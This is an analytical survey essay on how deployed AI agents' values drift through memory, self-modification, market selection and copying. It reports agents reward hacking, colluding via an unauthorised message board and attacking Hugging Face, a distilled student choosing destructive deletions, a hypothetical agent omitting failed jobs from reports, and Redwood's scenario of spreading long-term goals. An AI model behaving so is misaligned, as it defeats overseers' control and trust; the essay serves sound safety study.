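A workflow can become less safe even if the model inside it is just as likely to refuse. Shao and colleagues used a program called AFlow to improve an agent's coding workflow. The best workflow generated three answers and combined them, and refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to favour detailed answers, and refusals contain little detail. If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of refusing, all three would refuse 4.8% of the time, which is close to the observed 5.6%. Repeated attempts at one request usually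 agree more often than independent attempts would, so the close match may be partly luck.

The results on self-written tools are harder to interpret. Agents built on eight models wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a second, riskier one, and 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong. In about half of these failures the tool was insecure, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly. There was no comparison group that wrote a new tool each time, so it is unclear how much of the failure rate is due to reuse rather than ordinary bad programming.

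*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) provides that kind of comparison by giving each self-modifying agent a twin that can't modify itself. The agents are personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. In each of 48 sequences of tasks, an assistant may revise its instructions, its handling of memory or its tools. The researchers then freeze it and test both twins. The self-modifying assistants completed more tasks than their twins in all but one combination of model and type of change. However, they also had safety failures that their twins avoided, such as disclosing more than a recipient needed.

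SEABench can't show how common these failures are, because it searches for them and keeps tests that the unmodified twin passes. Some of the differences between the twins could also be due to chance. If two identical agents each fail a test 10% of the time, there is a 9% chance that the first fails while the second passes, and about a 38% chance that this happens at least once in five tries. Das and colleagues therefore also require a judge to trace each failure to a particular saved change. The judge is Kimi K2.5, which is also one of the three models they tested.

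### The running context

A long conversation can also shift a model's answers. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measures this by asking for the model's opinion and by giving it a choice of actions. It also separates deliberate persuasion by another agent from ordinary reading and research. The distinction matters for safeguards because a filter that blocks manipulative messages would not protect an agent that spent a week reading one-sided reports.

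If the agent saves notes from the conversation, a temporary shift can become lasting or spread to other systems that read the same notes.

### How much agents with frozen weights retain

Many of these experiments were designed to find failures, so they may exaggerate how strongly memory changes an agent in general. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents learn and keep when their tasks change over time. All the agents used Gemini 3.6 Flash with frozen weights. One method, ReasoningBank, saved lessons and retrieved the most similar one for each new task. GEPA rewrote part of the standing instructions. Meta-Harness could edit the instructions, the memory files and the code around the model.

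The agents worked through four series of 100 to 200 tasks, in blocks of 50. Average accuracy started at 62.0% and had risen by the end by 3.7 percentage points with GEPA, 2.5 with ReasoningBank and 1.4 with Meta-Harness. In the series that moved between three databases, the net change was close to zero or slightly negative for every method.

The agents had initially learned more than this, then lost some of it. The average gains measured right after each block were 6.2, 3.3 and 2.2 points, so 60% to 76% of the improvement remained at the end. But when the tasks came from very different fields, neither GEPA nor ReasoningBank showed any forgetting.

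The least durable habits were those that a later block penalised. In one block, users left out necessary details, so the agent had to ask for them. Agents asked in about 5% of cases before the block and, with Meta-Harness, in 60.8% after it. The next block supplied every detail and penalised needless questions. After that, the agent asked in 8.5% of cases when details were missing. Asking first is a skill here, but it resembles caution, and the agent acquired it and lost most of it within 100 tasks.

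*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported similarly modest gains on single-question tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.54 without memory and 0.59 with the best of more than ten methods, and several methods lowered its score, one to 0.48. Small gains in skill don't rule out large changes in conduct, however. Three rounds of saved strategies cut the coding agent's refusals by 45 points.

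### Telling values from knowledge, skill and obedience

An agent's behaviour may change because its knowledge, abilities or instructions have changed, even if its values have not. Outdated knowledge is the easiest of these causes to identify. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reports a test in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash always received the evidence it needed but still failed 36 of 306 questions. Judges from two model families agreed that in 16 of those failures it had used information that a later update had replaced. If an assistant sends a parcel to your old address because its information is out of date, correcting the address should fix the problem.

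Greater skill is harder to rule out as an explanation, because an agent with better instructions may do more harm simply by finishing what it would have attempted anyway. Zhang and colleagues address this by counting unsafe actions separately from completed harmful tasks. In one set of 316 paired runs, 50 changed from safe to unsafe when the agent had saved procedures, and 11 changed from unsafe to safe. In 24 of the 50, the agent never achieved the harmful goal, so success at completing the task can't explain those cases.

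The agent's unsafe rate was 53.4% when it was given relevant procedures, 43.4% with procedures chosen at random, and 39.1% with unrelated text of the same length as the relevant procedures. Most of the increase over unrelated text appeared only when the procedures suited the request, which suggests that the agent was following a usable plan. A general loss of concern about harm should appear whichever procedures the agent reads.

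Much of the tool drift seems to occur because models treat remarks about the user's private life as instructions for work. Dabas and colleagues found that biased memories shifted Llama-3.3-70B's internal state in the same direction as explicit orders to be hasty or cheap. Shifting the state back restored the right setting in 49 of 66 cases. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories cut its drift rate from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories.

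*DRIFTLENS* (2026) comes closer to measuring values, because it sorts the reasons a model gives into a fixed set of value categories. Stored details about a user's persona shifted this reasoning by 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations, depending on the model, and this effect was distinguishable from that of irrelevant details. But the reasons a model writes down may not drive its answer, and the study covers only single replies.

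Changes to weights are the best candidates for changed values, since they remain when the agent's notes are removed. The self-trained models in *Your Agent May Misevolve* did worse on several safety tests. Fewer refusals could still mean that a model had become more obedient to whoever was asking. Obedience is a less likely explanation for SEAgent's behaviour on phishing sites if nobody told it to click, though it may have become worse at recognising them.

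El and Zou's models misled people despite instructions to stay truthful, so greater obedience can't account for the change. The tests covered only the kinds of writing the models had trained on. Asking the same models for medical advice, or for an honest report of their own mistakes, would help show whether they had become less honest in general or only when trying to persuade people.

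## What the record of deployed models shows

To find out whether either route has shifted the values of the AI that people use, researchers would need three kinds of record. The first is each model version's share of use over time, with its release and retirement dates. The second is monthly results from the same test of values, given to versions whose weights stay fixed. The third is results from that test given to the live products on the same days.

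If users were moving between unchanged versions, each version's share of users would change but its score would not. If a product's score changed but the fixed version's did not, the developer probably replaced the model behind the name or rewrote its instructions. If the product was learning from its users, an account with months of history would gradually diverge from a new one. Parts of this record exist, and the best parts cover shares and dates.

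### Splitting an industry's growth

Economists have long faced a similar problem with factories. An industry can become more productive because its factories improve, because the better ones win a larger share of output, or because efficient factories open while poor ones close. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, split the growth of US manufacturing into these parts. Their preferred method adds up five terms:

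- **Within:** each continuing factory's change in productivity, multiplied by its old share.
- **Between:** each continuing factory's change in share, multiplied by the gap between its old productivity and the industry's old average.
- **Cross:** each continuing factory's change in share, multiplied by its change in productivity.
- **Entry:** each new factory's share, multiplied by the gap between its productivity and the old average.
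- **Exit:** the same product for each factory that closed, using its old share and productivity, with the sign reversed.

Between 1977 and 1987, productivity in the average industry grew by 10.24%. The within term supplied 48% of that growth, and entry and exit together supplied 26%. The between term was −8%, so factories that started out more productive did not gain share on the whole. The cross term was 34%, which means that factories that improved generally gained share.

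The split depends on the method. When Foster and colleagues averaged each factory's share and productivity over the two dates, which removes the cross term, the within part rose to 65% and the between part to 10%. The form of the Price equation used earlier weights each change by the new share, so the within part would include the cross term and come to 82%. Only the contribution of entry and exit stayed nearly the same.

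Candour scores can take the place of productivity. Suppose product A has 60% of use and scores 80, B has 30% and scores 60, and C has 10% and scores 50. A year later, A has dropped to 40% of use but scores 85, because its developer replaced the model behind it. B has 35% and still scores 60. C has closed, and a new product, D, has 25% and scores 70. The average, weighted by use, has risen from 71 to 72.5, and the table splits the gain of 1.5 points in two ways.

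| Part | Counting products | Counting model versions |
|---|---|---|
| Within | +3.00 | 0 |
| Between | −2.35 | −0.55 |
| Cross | −1.00 | 0 |
| Entry and exit | +1.85 | +2.05 |
| Total | +1.50 | +1.50 |

A's improvement is the largest item when each product is counted as one system. No individual version improved, so counting by version attributes the gain to old models leaving and new ones arriving.

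The length of the interval matters too. Factories opened within the past year accounted for 1% of US manufacturing employment, while those opened within the past ten years accounted for 26%. AI versions are replaced so quickly that a single year is a long interval for them.

### How quickly users leave a version

The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where application developers can buy access to models from nearly every major AI company and switch between them by changing one line of text. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reconstructs OpenRouter's weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026 and follows 62 "frontier" versions, those that ranked in the top tenth for capability when they entered the market. Counting from the end of a four-week launch period, the median frontier version lost half its share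 of revenue in 12 weeks and kept about 4% of its original share after a year, with its weights unchanged since release.

Newer versions from rival companies accounted for about four fifths of the lost share. The company's own newer versions accounted for between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers are assumed to stay with one developer, and price cuts on older versions accounted for almost none. Applications that relied on older versions grew slightly faster than the rest, so the whole decline came from customers switching their applications to other versions.

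Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an extreme case. Early in 2025 it earned more than 80% of paid revenue on the marketplace. Anthropic released a successor in late February, and a month later the older model's share had fallen to about a quarter of that level. Customers who moved to the successor stayed with Anthropic.

Developers usually retire a version long after most customers have left. Zhang and colleagues found a median service life of 16 months across 141 dated versions from four companies. The final notice of retirement came about 11 months after release, when the median version had 2.5% of its peak share. Retirement still forces the remaining users off the version. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how software handles these shutdowns, reports that Anthropic retired every Claude 3 model between October 2025 and April 2026 on 60 to 114 days' notice, and that OpenAI scheduled six older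 models, including GPT-4, to shut down on 23 October 2026.

How fast a version loses its share of use depends on what people use it for. A frontier version's share halves in nine weeks in programming and 29 weeks in role-play, and it doesn't measurably decline in translation. Zhang and colleagues can predict most of these rates from how much each kind of user cares about capability and how fast rivals are improving, but their formula implies a half-life of only about 18 weeks for role-play. The researchers' explanation for the 11-week difference is that people go on adopting a role-play model for much of its first year, which hides part of the decline. Users' attachment to a familiar character is another possible explanation.

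OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily. The data omit consumer products such as ChatGPT, where the company moves everyone to a new default model at once, and large firms with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly. Even on OpenRouter, only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in the latest month, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which uses licensed data from the marketplace. The heaviest users drive much of the turnover. When Zhang and colleagues weighted applications by usage, the weekly rate at which model versions lost share within applications roughly doubled.

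### What predicts a version's share

Capability predicts share very strongly. Zhang and colleagues compare versions from the same developer in the same week, and estimate that a version one standard deviation more capable has about 15 times the share, while one that costs twice as much has about 40% less. This probably understates the effect of price, because expensive versions may have advantages that are missing from the data. But *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, also concluded that price alone explains little about usage.

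No one has measured whether a model's values predict its share. The estimates above account for capability, price, speed, the amount of text a model can read and whether its weights are public, but not for honesty, sycophancy or any other disposition. Researchers could in principle easily add a score for one, since many such tests exist, but the result might not be very informative. If they could estimate the effect of candour only as precisely as Zhang and colleagues estimated that of capability, a one-standard-deviation difference in candour would have to double or halve a version's share before they could distinguish the effect from chance. A much smaller effect could still matter if it acted on successive generations of models.

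Experiments on users give a partial substitute, though their results appear to conflict. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), people talked to AI models about their personal conflicts. They trusted a sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, although it left them less willing to repair the conflict. This preference would let flattery spread through a market even if no individual model changed.

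In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make economic decisions, some with the help of an ordinary chatbot and some with one told to be more sycophantic. Even the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's first inclination. The more sycophantic one was 59 points more likely to do so. People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were slightly less keen to use it again.

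The two results are compatible if people like some validation but already get about as much as they want from typical chatbots. Users' choices would then favour flattery over bluntness up to a point and penalise it beyond that. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with one designed to avoid sycophancy, while Conlon and Schwardmann started from a typical chatbot and made it more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no tendency for newer models to be more sycophantic. If the market were strongly rewarding ever more flattery, newer models should have shown at least some increase.

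This is modest evidence that competition can reward better-aligned models, or at least hold back worse ones. Some of the reward for capability may also be a reward for alignment, because an agent that reliably does what its user asked is both more capable and better aligned. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured reliability could inflate their estimate for capability, though their checks suggest the effect is small. None of this evidence applies to faults that customers can't see.

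### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 the company made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested online within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users.

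*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something like one, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Only 381 accounts wrote these posts, so they are a poor guide to what most users felt, but they do show that people wanted the model back for more than one reason. Some had spent months learning how to get good work out of it, and many objected mainly to having no choice.

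OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The protests had kept the model available for about six months after GPT-5 replaced it. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so 0.1% could have been several hundred thousand people. The figure also understates the model's appeal, because people on free accounts couldn't select it.

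GPT-4o contributed to this only by answering people in the way its training had disposed it to, which required no plan to stay in service. Users liked how it wrote and complained when it disappeared, and the company responded. In selection terms, the model's manner raised its fitness by keeping it in service. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of successive GPT models, recounts one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal. Hendrycks lists this kind of charm among the traits that could help an AI spread.

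The campaign may have had a larger effect on GPT-4o's successors than on GPT-4o. OpenAI says the feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more warmth and control over the assistant's personality. If so, OpenAI's decisions carried part of what people valued in GPT-4o into later models, whether or not those models inherited any of its weights. A survey that recorded only GPT-4o's share would miss this influence.

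The case is also evidence of selection in the other direction. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) tested ChatGPT in 20-turn conversations where a simulated user brought up conspiracy theories, manic ideas and pseudoscience. In the ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5, counting sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and reinforcement of delusions. GPT-5 was still sycophantic nearly once per turn. OpenAI moved most of its users to the better-behaved model by changing the default, against the wishes of the most vocal users.

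Those users didn't choose GPT-5 in a competitive market, so the change is weak evidence of what customers reward. It came after months of bad publicity about chatbots and delusions, and after lawsuits over the harm. Kirgis and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that companies' policies can influence these behaviours. This fits Boudry and Friederich's comparison with airlines.

### Retesting a product under the same name

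A product's behaviour can change greatly while its name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues ran their scenarios on the chat version of GPT-5 through OpenAI's API in early October 2025, and compared the results with another team's tests from mid-August. The model had shown roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, but by October the good outweighed the bad by a similar margin. The equivalent API for GPT-4o gave much the same results both times, so a change in the test is unlikely to explain the difference.

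OpenAI most likely replaced the model without announcing it. The researchers used a model name ending in "latest", which OpenAI can point to a new version at any time. An interface of this kind also gives a model no memory of earlier conversations, so those conversations could not have improved its behavior unless OpenAI had trained it further. If OpenAI did replace the model, this was a version update like those described earlier, and it reached every user of that name at once.

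Changes that come from replacing one model with another are easier to see. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) put the same scripted conversations to xAI's Grok 3 in February 2026 and to Grok 4.3 in July. The newer model no longer shifted its answers to suit liberal users, but it still did for conservative ones. *The Moving Target* ran five trustworthiness tests on three generations of each of four open model lines, and scores changed between consecutive generations by much more than chance would produce. Each generation is a fixed file, so learning during use can't explain these changes.

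A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested one pinned version of a hosted model on moral questions in June and again in August. By August, one of the measured biases had halved, a closely related one had not changed, and the model had begun refusing two questions about veterinary medicine. The provider appeared to have changed the conditions under which the model reasons before answering.

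Changing how much a model reasons can look like a change in its values, or hide one. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved as well as one trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as that share rose. A provider that shortened a model's reasoning to save money could therefore expose a disposition that earlier tests had missed, and a monthly survey would record it as drift.

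Some apparent drift is only noise. Kaplan recommends first testing an unchanged model against itself to see how large a difference chance can produce. Where researchers have tracked several chatbots at once, each chatbot's answers have changed less over time than they differed from those of other chatbots. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) repeated its questions in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. After 25 days, the judgements of presidential actions from four model configurations differed from their earlier ones by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points. On any one day, they differed from those of the other models by 0.67 to 0.88 points. The chatbots could search the web, so part of the change over time may reflect the news.

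The nearest thing to learning in this record comes from *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), which analysed four weeks of conversations between users and GPT-4.1. Over that period, the model increasingly responded to distress by setting boundaries or referring people elsewhere, but it challenged what they said hardly any more often. The mix of emotional states that users expressed did not detectably change. This steady trend could have come from accumulated conversation or from adjustments by OpenAI. Opening new accounts in the fourth week would have helped to separate the two, because only OpenAI's adjustments would have affected those accounts.

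Tests also have to use the product that people use. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the programming interface as in the chat interface, while GPT-5 showed slightly less. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) also found differences between the two. Even in the chat interface, the name on the screen may not identify the model that replies. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) notes that from September 2025 ChatGPT could switch a sensitive conversation to another model partway through, whichever model the user had picked.

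Much of this evidence is lost when a developer retires a model. Grok 3 is no longer available to query, so the Grok comparison was possible only because its author had saved the earlier conversations. OpenAI never published a dated version of the later GPT-4o that people campaigned to keep, and the most recent dated version is from November 2024. Linking values to adoption will require testing each version while its developer still runs it, which for the median version means within 16 months of release.

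## When changes learned by one system are copied into others

What an AI system learns is stored in files of weights, notes or code that anyone with access can copy whole into other systems, even after the developer retires the original. A change that starts inside one system can therefore spread by selection. Change within individuals and selection among them combine less readily in animals, because most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies.

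Lamarck thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives, such as a giraffe's neck lengthened by stretching. This rarely happens in animals, because changes to the body seldom reach the genes in eggs and sperm. It is normal in AI, because copying a fine-tuned model also copies the changes that fine-tuning made to its weights.

In the Baldwin effect, animals that can learn a useful behaviour survive and breed, and over many generations selection may favour those born needing less practice to learn it. The offspring don't inherit anything their parents learned. Something similar would happen in AI if developers kept choosing the models that were easiest to teach to check their own work, until one did it without being taught.

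### A rare change that copying makes common

In a hypothetical example, a company runs 1,000 agents on the same frozen weights but with separate memories. Each agent reports 90% of its failed jobs. In January one agent saves a note that leaving out failures earns better ratings, and it starts reporting only 40%. In February the company replaces 499 of the other agents with copies of this top-rated one, including its memory. Half the agents now report 40% of their failed jobs, and the average across all 1,000 is 65%.

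| Interval | Selection | Change in scores | Total, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| February | −24.95 | 0 | −24.95 |
| Both months, measured as one | 0 | −25.00 | −25.00 |

In a month-by-month analysis, selection accounts for almost the whole fall in honesty. An analyst who measures only at the start of January and the end of February finds no selection, because every agent started with the same score and growth therefore couldn't covary with honesty. The Price equation then counts the whole fall as change within agents, multiplying the one agent's 50-point decline by the half of the population that descends from it. Both analyses are correct, but only the monthly one shows that a single agent changed.

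There was a dishonest agent to copy only because of the note, and if that agent had not been copied, the average would have fallen by just a twentieth of a point.

If the copies had started with empty memories, much as young animals do, they would have scored 90% again. Selection would still have contributed −24.95 points in February, but the difference between parent and copies would have cancelled that by adding 24.95.

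The company could instead have kept all its agents and pasted the note into 499 other memories. The average would again have ended at 65%, but the February fall would count as within-system change, because no agent gained or lost copies. An analyst who treats each note as a member of the population would still call the fall selection.

### Family trees of open models

People routinely copy and change models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced family trees among the 1.86 million models there. A "child" might be a fine-tuned version of its parent, a compressed version, or an add-on that adjusts the parent's behaviour.

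Most of a model's derivatives can descend from just a few of its direct children. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives, including 18 direct children. Only two of those children had derivatives of their own, so the remaining 128 all descend from those two. If one of the two had acquired an unwanted behavior during fine-tuning, it could have passed that behavior to many later models.

Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing the models' metadata, such as their licences, languages and tasks. Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs. But siblings made by fine-tuning were more like each other than like their parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite, because two siblings would differ from each other by both sets of changes and from their parent by only one. The siblings must therefore have tended to change in the same direction.

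Licences changed in about 15% of parent-child pairs, usually from restrictive or commercial terms towards looser ones, even where the parent's terms may not have allowed the change. Children also tended to list fewer languages, with a strong drift towards English, and their documentation was about half as long as their parents'.

When the changes made in passing on a trait tend in the same direction, they can shift a population without any selection. Biased rewriting may have done this in Vallinder and Hughes's Donor Game. Similarly, if most people who fine-tune open models use examples without refusals, refusals could become rarer in every lineage, even if models that refuse have as many descendants as other models.

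The study is much better evidence about how people modify models than about the models' values. For example, a child model that no longer lists French may flatter its users as much as its parent did. Siblings may also resemble each other partly because software fills in the same fields automatically, since about 30% of derivatives had documentation that mentioned automatic generation.

A merged model is made by combining the weights of two or more others, so it has several parents. Laufer and colleagues liken this to sexual reproduction. Merges were much rarer than other derivatives, and the comparison of related models leaves them out, so it provides no evidence about which parent's traits a merged model tends to keep.

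### Traits hidden in training data

A model can also inherit a trait from a model whose weights it never received. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that this can pass on traits with no visible connection to the outputs, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher to love cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed anything that wasn't a number. A student trained on the lists then often named cats as its favourite animal. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model.

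Subliminal learning may be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace it to LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

The effect also depended on the student's standing instructions. In one test with a wolf-loving teacher, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same instructions as in training, but in only 13% when it had none. The untrained model mentioned them in 9%. Nief and colleagues couldn't examine OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service trains models.

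Filtered training data can pass on more worrying traits too. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher agent to prefer deleting things, then had it write plans for 400 safe tasks such as listing files. They removed every plan that mentioned deletion or anything like it and trained a student on the rest. On new tasks where deleting was one option among several, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. When the agents could act over several turns, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

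The result ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs. The data were also closer to the tested behaviour than lists of numbers are, because the plans came from the same kind of agent with the same tools. Dang and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so they didn't test whether the transfer would also occur with full fine-tuning. Their filter may even have helped transfer the trait. It removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans, and they found that such filtering can leave a pattern across the remaining data that isn't visible in any single example.

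Distillation of this kind passes traits on only partially. If a teacher chose deletion first on 90% of tasks and its student on 35.5%, and each later student kept the same fraction of its teacher's rate, the rate would fall to 14% in the second generation and about 6% in the third. Hidden transfer can introduce an unwanted trait into a new line of models, but the trait would probably need selection or further training to stay common.

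### Shared notes and updates from a whole fleet

Sharing notes is faster than training and needs no access to weights. A saved procedure that makes one agent more likely to take unsafe actions can do the same to any agent that reads it. If 1,000 agents share a library of procedures, a bad entry can affect them all by the next task, and deleting it can help them all just as quickly.

Public text can also spread a chance trait from one instance of a model to others. Redwood Research gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a period often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X.

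Developers can also pool experience from many copies of a model, train one new set of weights on it, and give those weights to every copy. A trick that one copy finds can then spread to the others if training rewards it. Little public evidence exists about deployed agents that learn this way, but training a single model can work similarly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in one training run increasingly tried elaborate ways to cheat, and that the training reinforced this behaviour. Later copies then started with the habits that earlier attempts had produced.

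### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system in which agents edit their own code and a program selects among the results. It takes its name partly from the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. The new system uses test results instead of proofs:

1. The researchers start an archive with one coding agent. It consists of a frozen language model and code that lets the model run commands and edit files.
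2. A program picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
3. The parent studies the logs of its own test performance, proposes one improvement and writes it into a copy of its code, creating a child.
4. The child takes a coding benchmark, beginning with ten tasks and moving on to more if it does well.
5. If the child runs properly and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the program discards it, and the cycle begins again with a new parent.

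After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, compared with 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The program selects when it picks parents and discards broken children. The change happens when a parent rewrites its code to make a child, while the parent itself stays unchanged in the archive. If every agent counts as a system, this rewriting is transmission, though someone who regards the whole archive as one AI would call all of it within-system change. People set the selection criterion by choosing the benchmark and writing the rule for picking parents, neither of which the agents could edit.

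Inherited improvements helped agents keep improving. When the original agent did all the editing, scores rose early and then levelled off. The archive also helped, since two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their parents. Keeping only the latest version worked less well because one bad edit made later improvements harder.

These improvements can also transfer to a different model. The researchers had evolved the SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without any further training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of problems when they ran it in the first agent's code and 59.5% when they ran it in the evolved code.

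The benchmarks measured coding, so an agent that skipped a safety check to solve more problems would have ranked higher in the archive. Zhang and colleagues warn that such a loop could amplify misalignment over generations if its tests leave out safety. They found no harmful behaviour in their own agents, though these worked only on coding tasks in isolated environments.

Later systems give agents more control over the process. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. People may still set the criterion for success in such a system if they choose the tests. Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, measures success differently. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search by the productivity of an agent's clade, which is an ancestor and all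 its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score could then be a good parent if its descendants keep improving.

### How a motive might spread during deployment

Redwood Research argues that a model's motives at release may be a poor guide to its motives after months of use. Its argument concerns fitness-seekers, AIs that mainly want to do well in training and evaluation. Many would be relatively safe at first, because an instance that cares only about the reward for its current task has little reason to plan ahead or help other instances.

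One instance of an AI might adopt a more ambitious goal by chance or because someone gave it a very ambitious task. It might also do so after reconsidering what it wants, since seeking reward makes little sense in deployment if no training is taking place. The instance could then pass on its new goal through memory files, messages, shared code or later training.

Long-term goals would have an advantage in this process because almost any large, long-term project goes better with more helpers, while an instance whose goal is a high score on today's task gains nothing by recruiting others. Coordinated, long-term goals could therefore replace short-sighted ones, even if training had produced only short-sighted goals.

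Redwood Research says such a goal might need to arise only once, but this is true only if the goal spreads well enough. If each instance that adopts the goal passes it to 0.8 others on average, a single case leads to about five in total and then the spread stops. If each passes it to 1.2 others on average, the goal could reach 1,000 new instances per round after 38 rounds. Even then, about two thirds of such outbreaks would die out early by chance, assuming the number of recruits per instance follows a Poisson distribution. The argument therefore depends on how readily instances adopt one another's goals, as well as on how often an ambitious goal appears.

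Redwood Research describes the analysis as speculative. It considers this the most plausible way for AIs used inside a company to directly cause a catastrophic loss of control, but it finds all such ways implausible at present.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence about how readily agents adopt each other's goals. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation in which each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them began communicating through an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) in August.

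Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They wanted to learn how the evaluation scored them so they could cheat undetected, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. Of 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack, more than 90% joined in. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as out of bounds, but thought it would help the group's research and were inclined to help their peers.

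OpenAI didn't retrain the agents between their first messages and the attack, so this behaviour spread through text alone. But around 95% of the agents involved ran on the same internal model, and readiness to join was presumably already in its weights. If a system is just its weights, then one frozen system behaved differently in new surroundings, whereas if it also includes an agent's accumulated context, hundreds of systems changed within days. Selection between agents played little part either way, since joining the attack didn't lead to more copies of an agent.

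Earlier training helps explain why they were so ready. OpenAI found that agents started using an unauthorised message board during training in May, and that this kind of communication became more common over a training run that contributed to the internal model. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training agents to work in teams.

In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the software that hosted the first board, which erased the messages. Agents had created a new board by 8 July. Stored text can't easily explain why they did this again, so the cause was probably the model's dispositions together with similar circumstances. The attack, by contrast, developed from information and requests that agents posted on the new board.

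The incident supports part of Redwood's argument. OpenAI lists four patterns of misalignment behind it, one of which is agents adopting goals from one another. Wijk and colleagues also report that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an AI that cared only about its own reward wouldn't do. But the goal they shared was to pass an evaluation, so the incident doesn't show that a rare, long-term ambition would spread as easily among agents that had no use for it.

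### When selection favours systems that resist change

Selection can also favour systems that stay the same. A bank that has spent months testing an assistant will want it to behave next year as it did in the tests. If memory makes some assistants unreliable and the bank replaces them, the assistants that change least will make up a growing share of those that remain.

This advantage can be large. Suppose that in each round of copying, a tenth of the learning agents change for the worse and their owners delete them. The learning agents would then have to spread 11% faster than the unchanging ones to keep their share. As the unchanging ones took over, the within-system term of the Price equation would shrink towards zero, although no agent had become more stable.

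The advantage depends on the environment. When tasks change, a system that can't adapt may lose users. In Lo and Zhao's model, learning helps a lineage keep up. The Darwin Gödel Machine discards any agent that can no longer edit code, which selects against one kind of stability.

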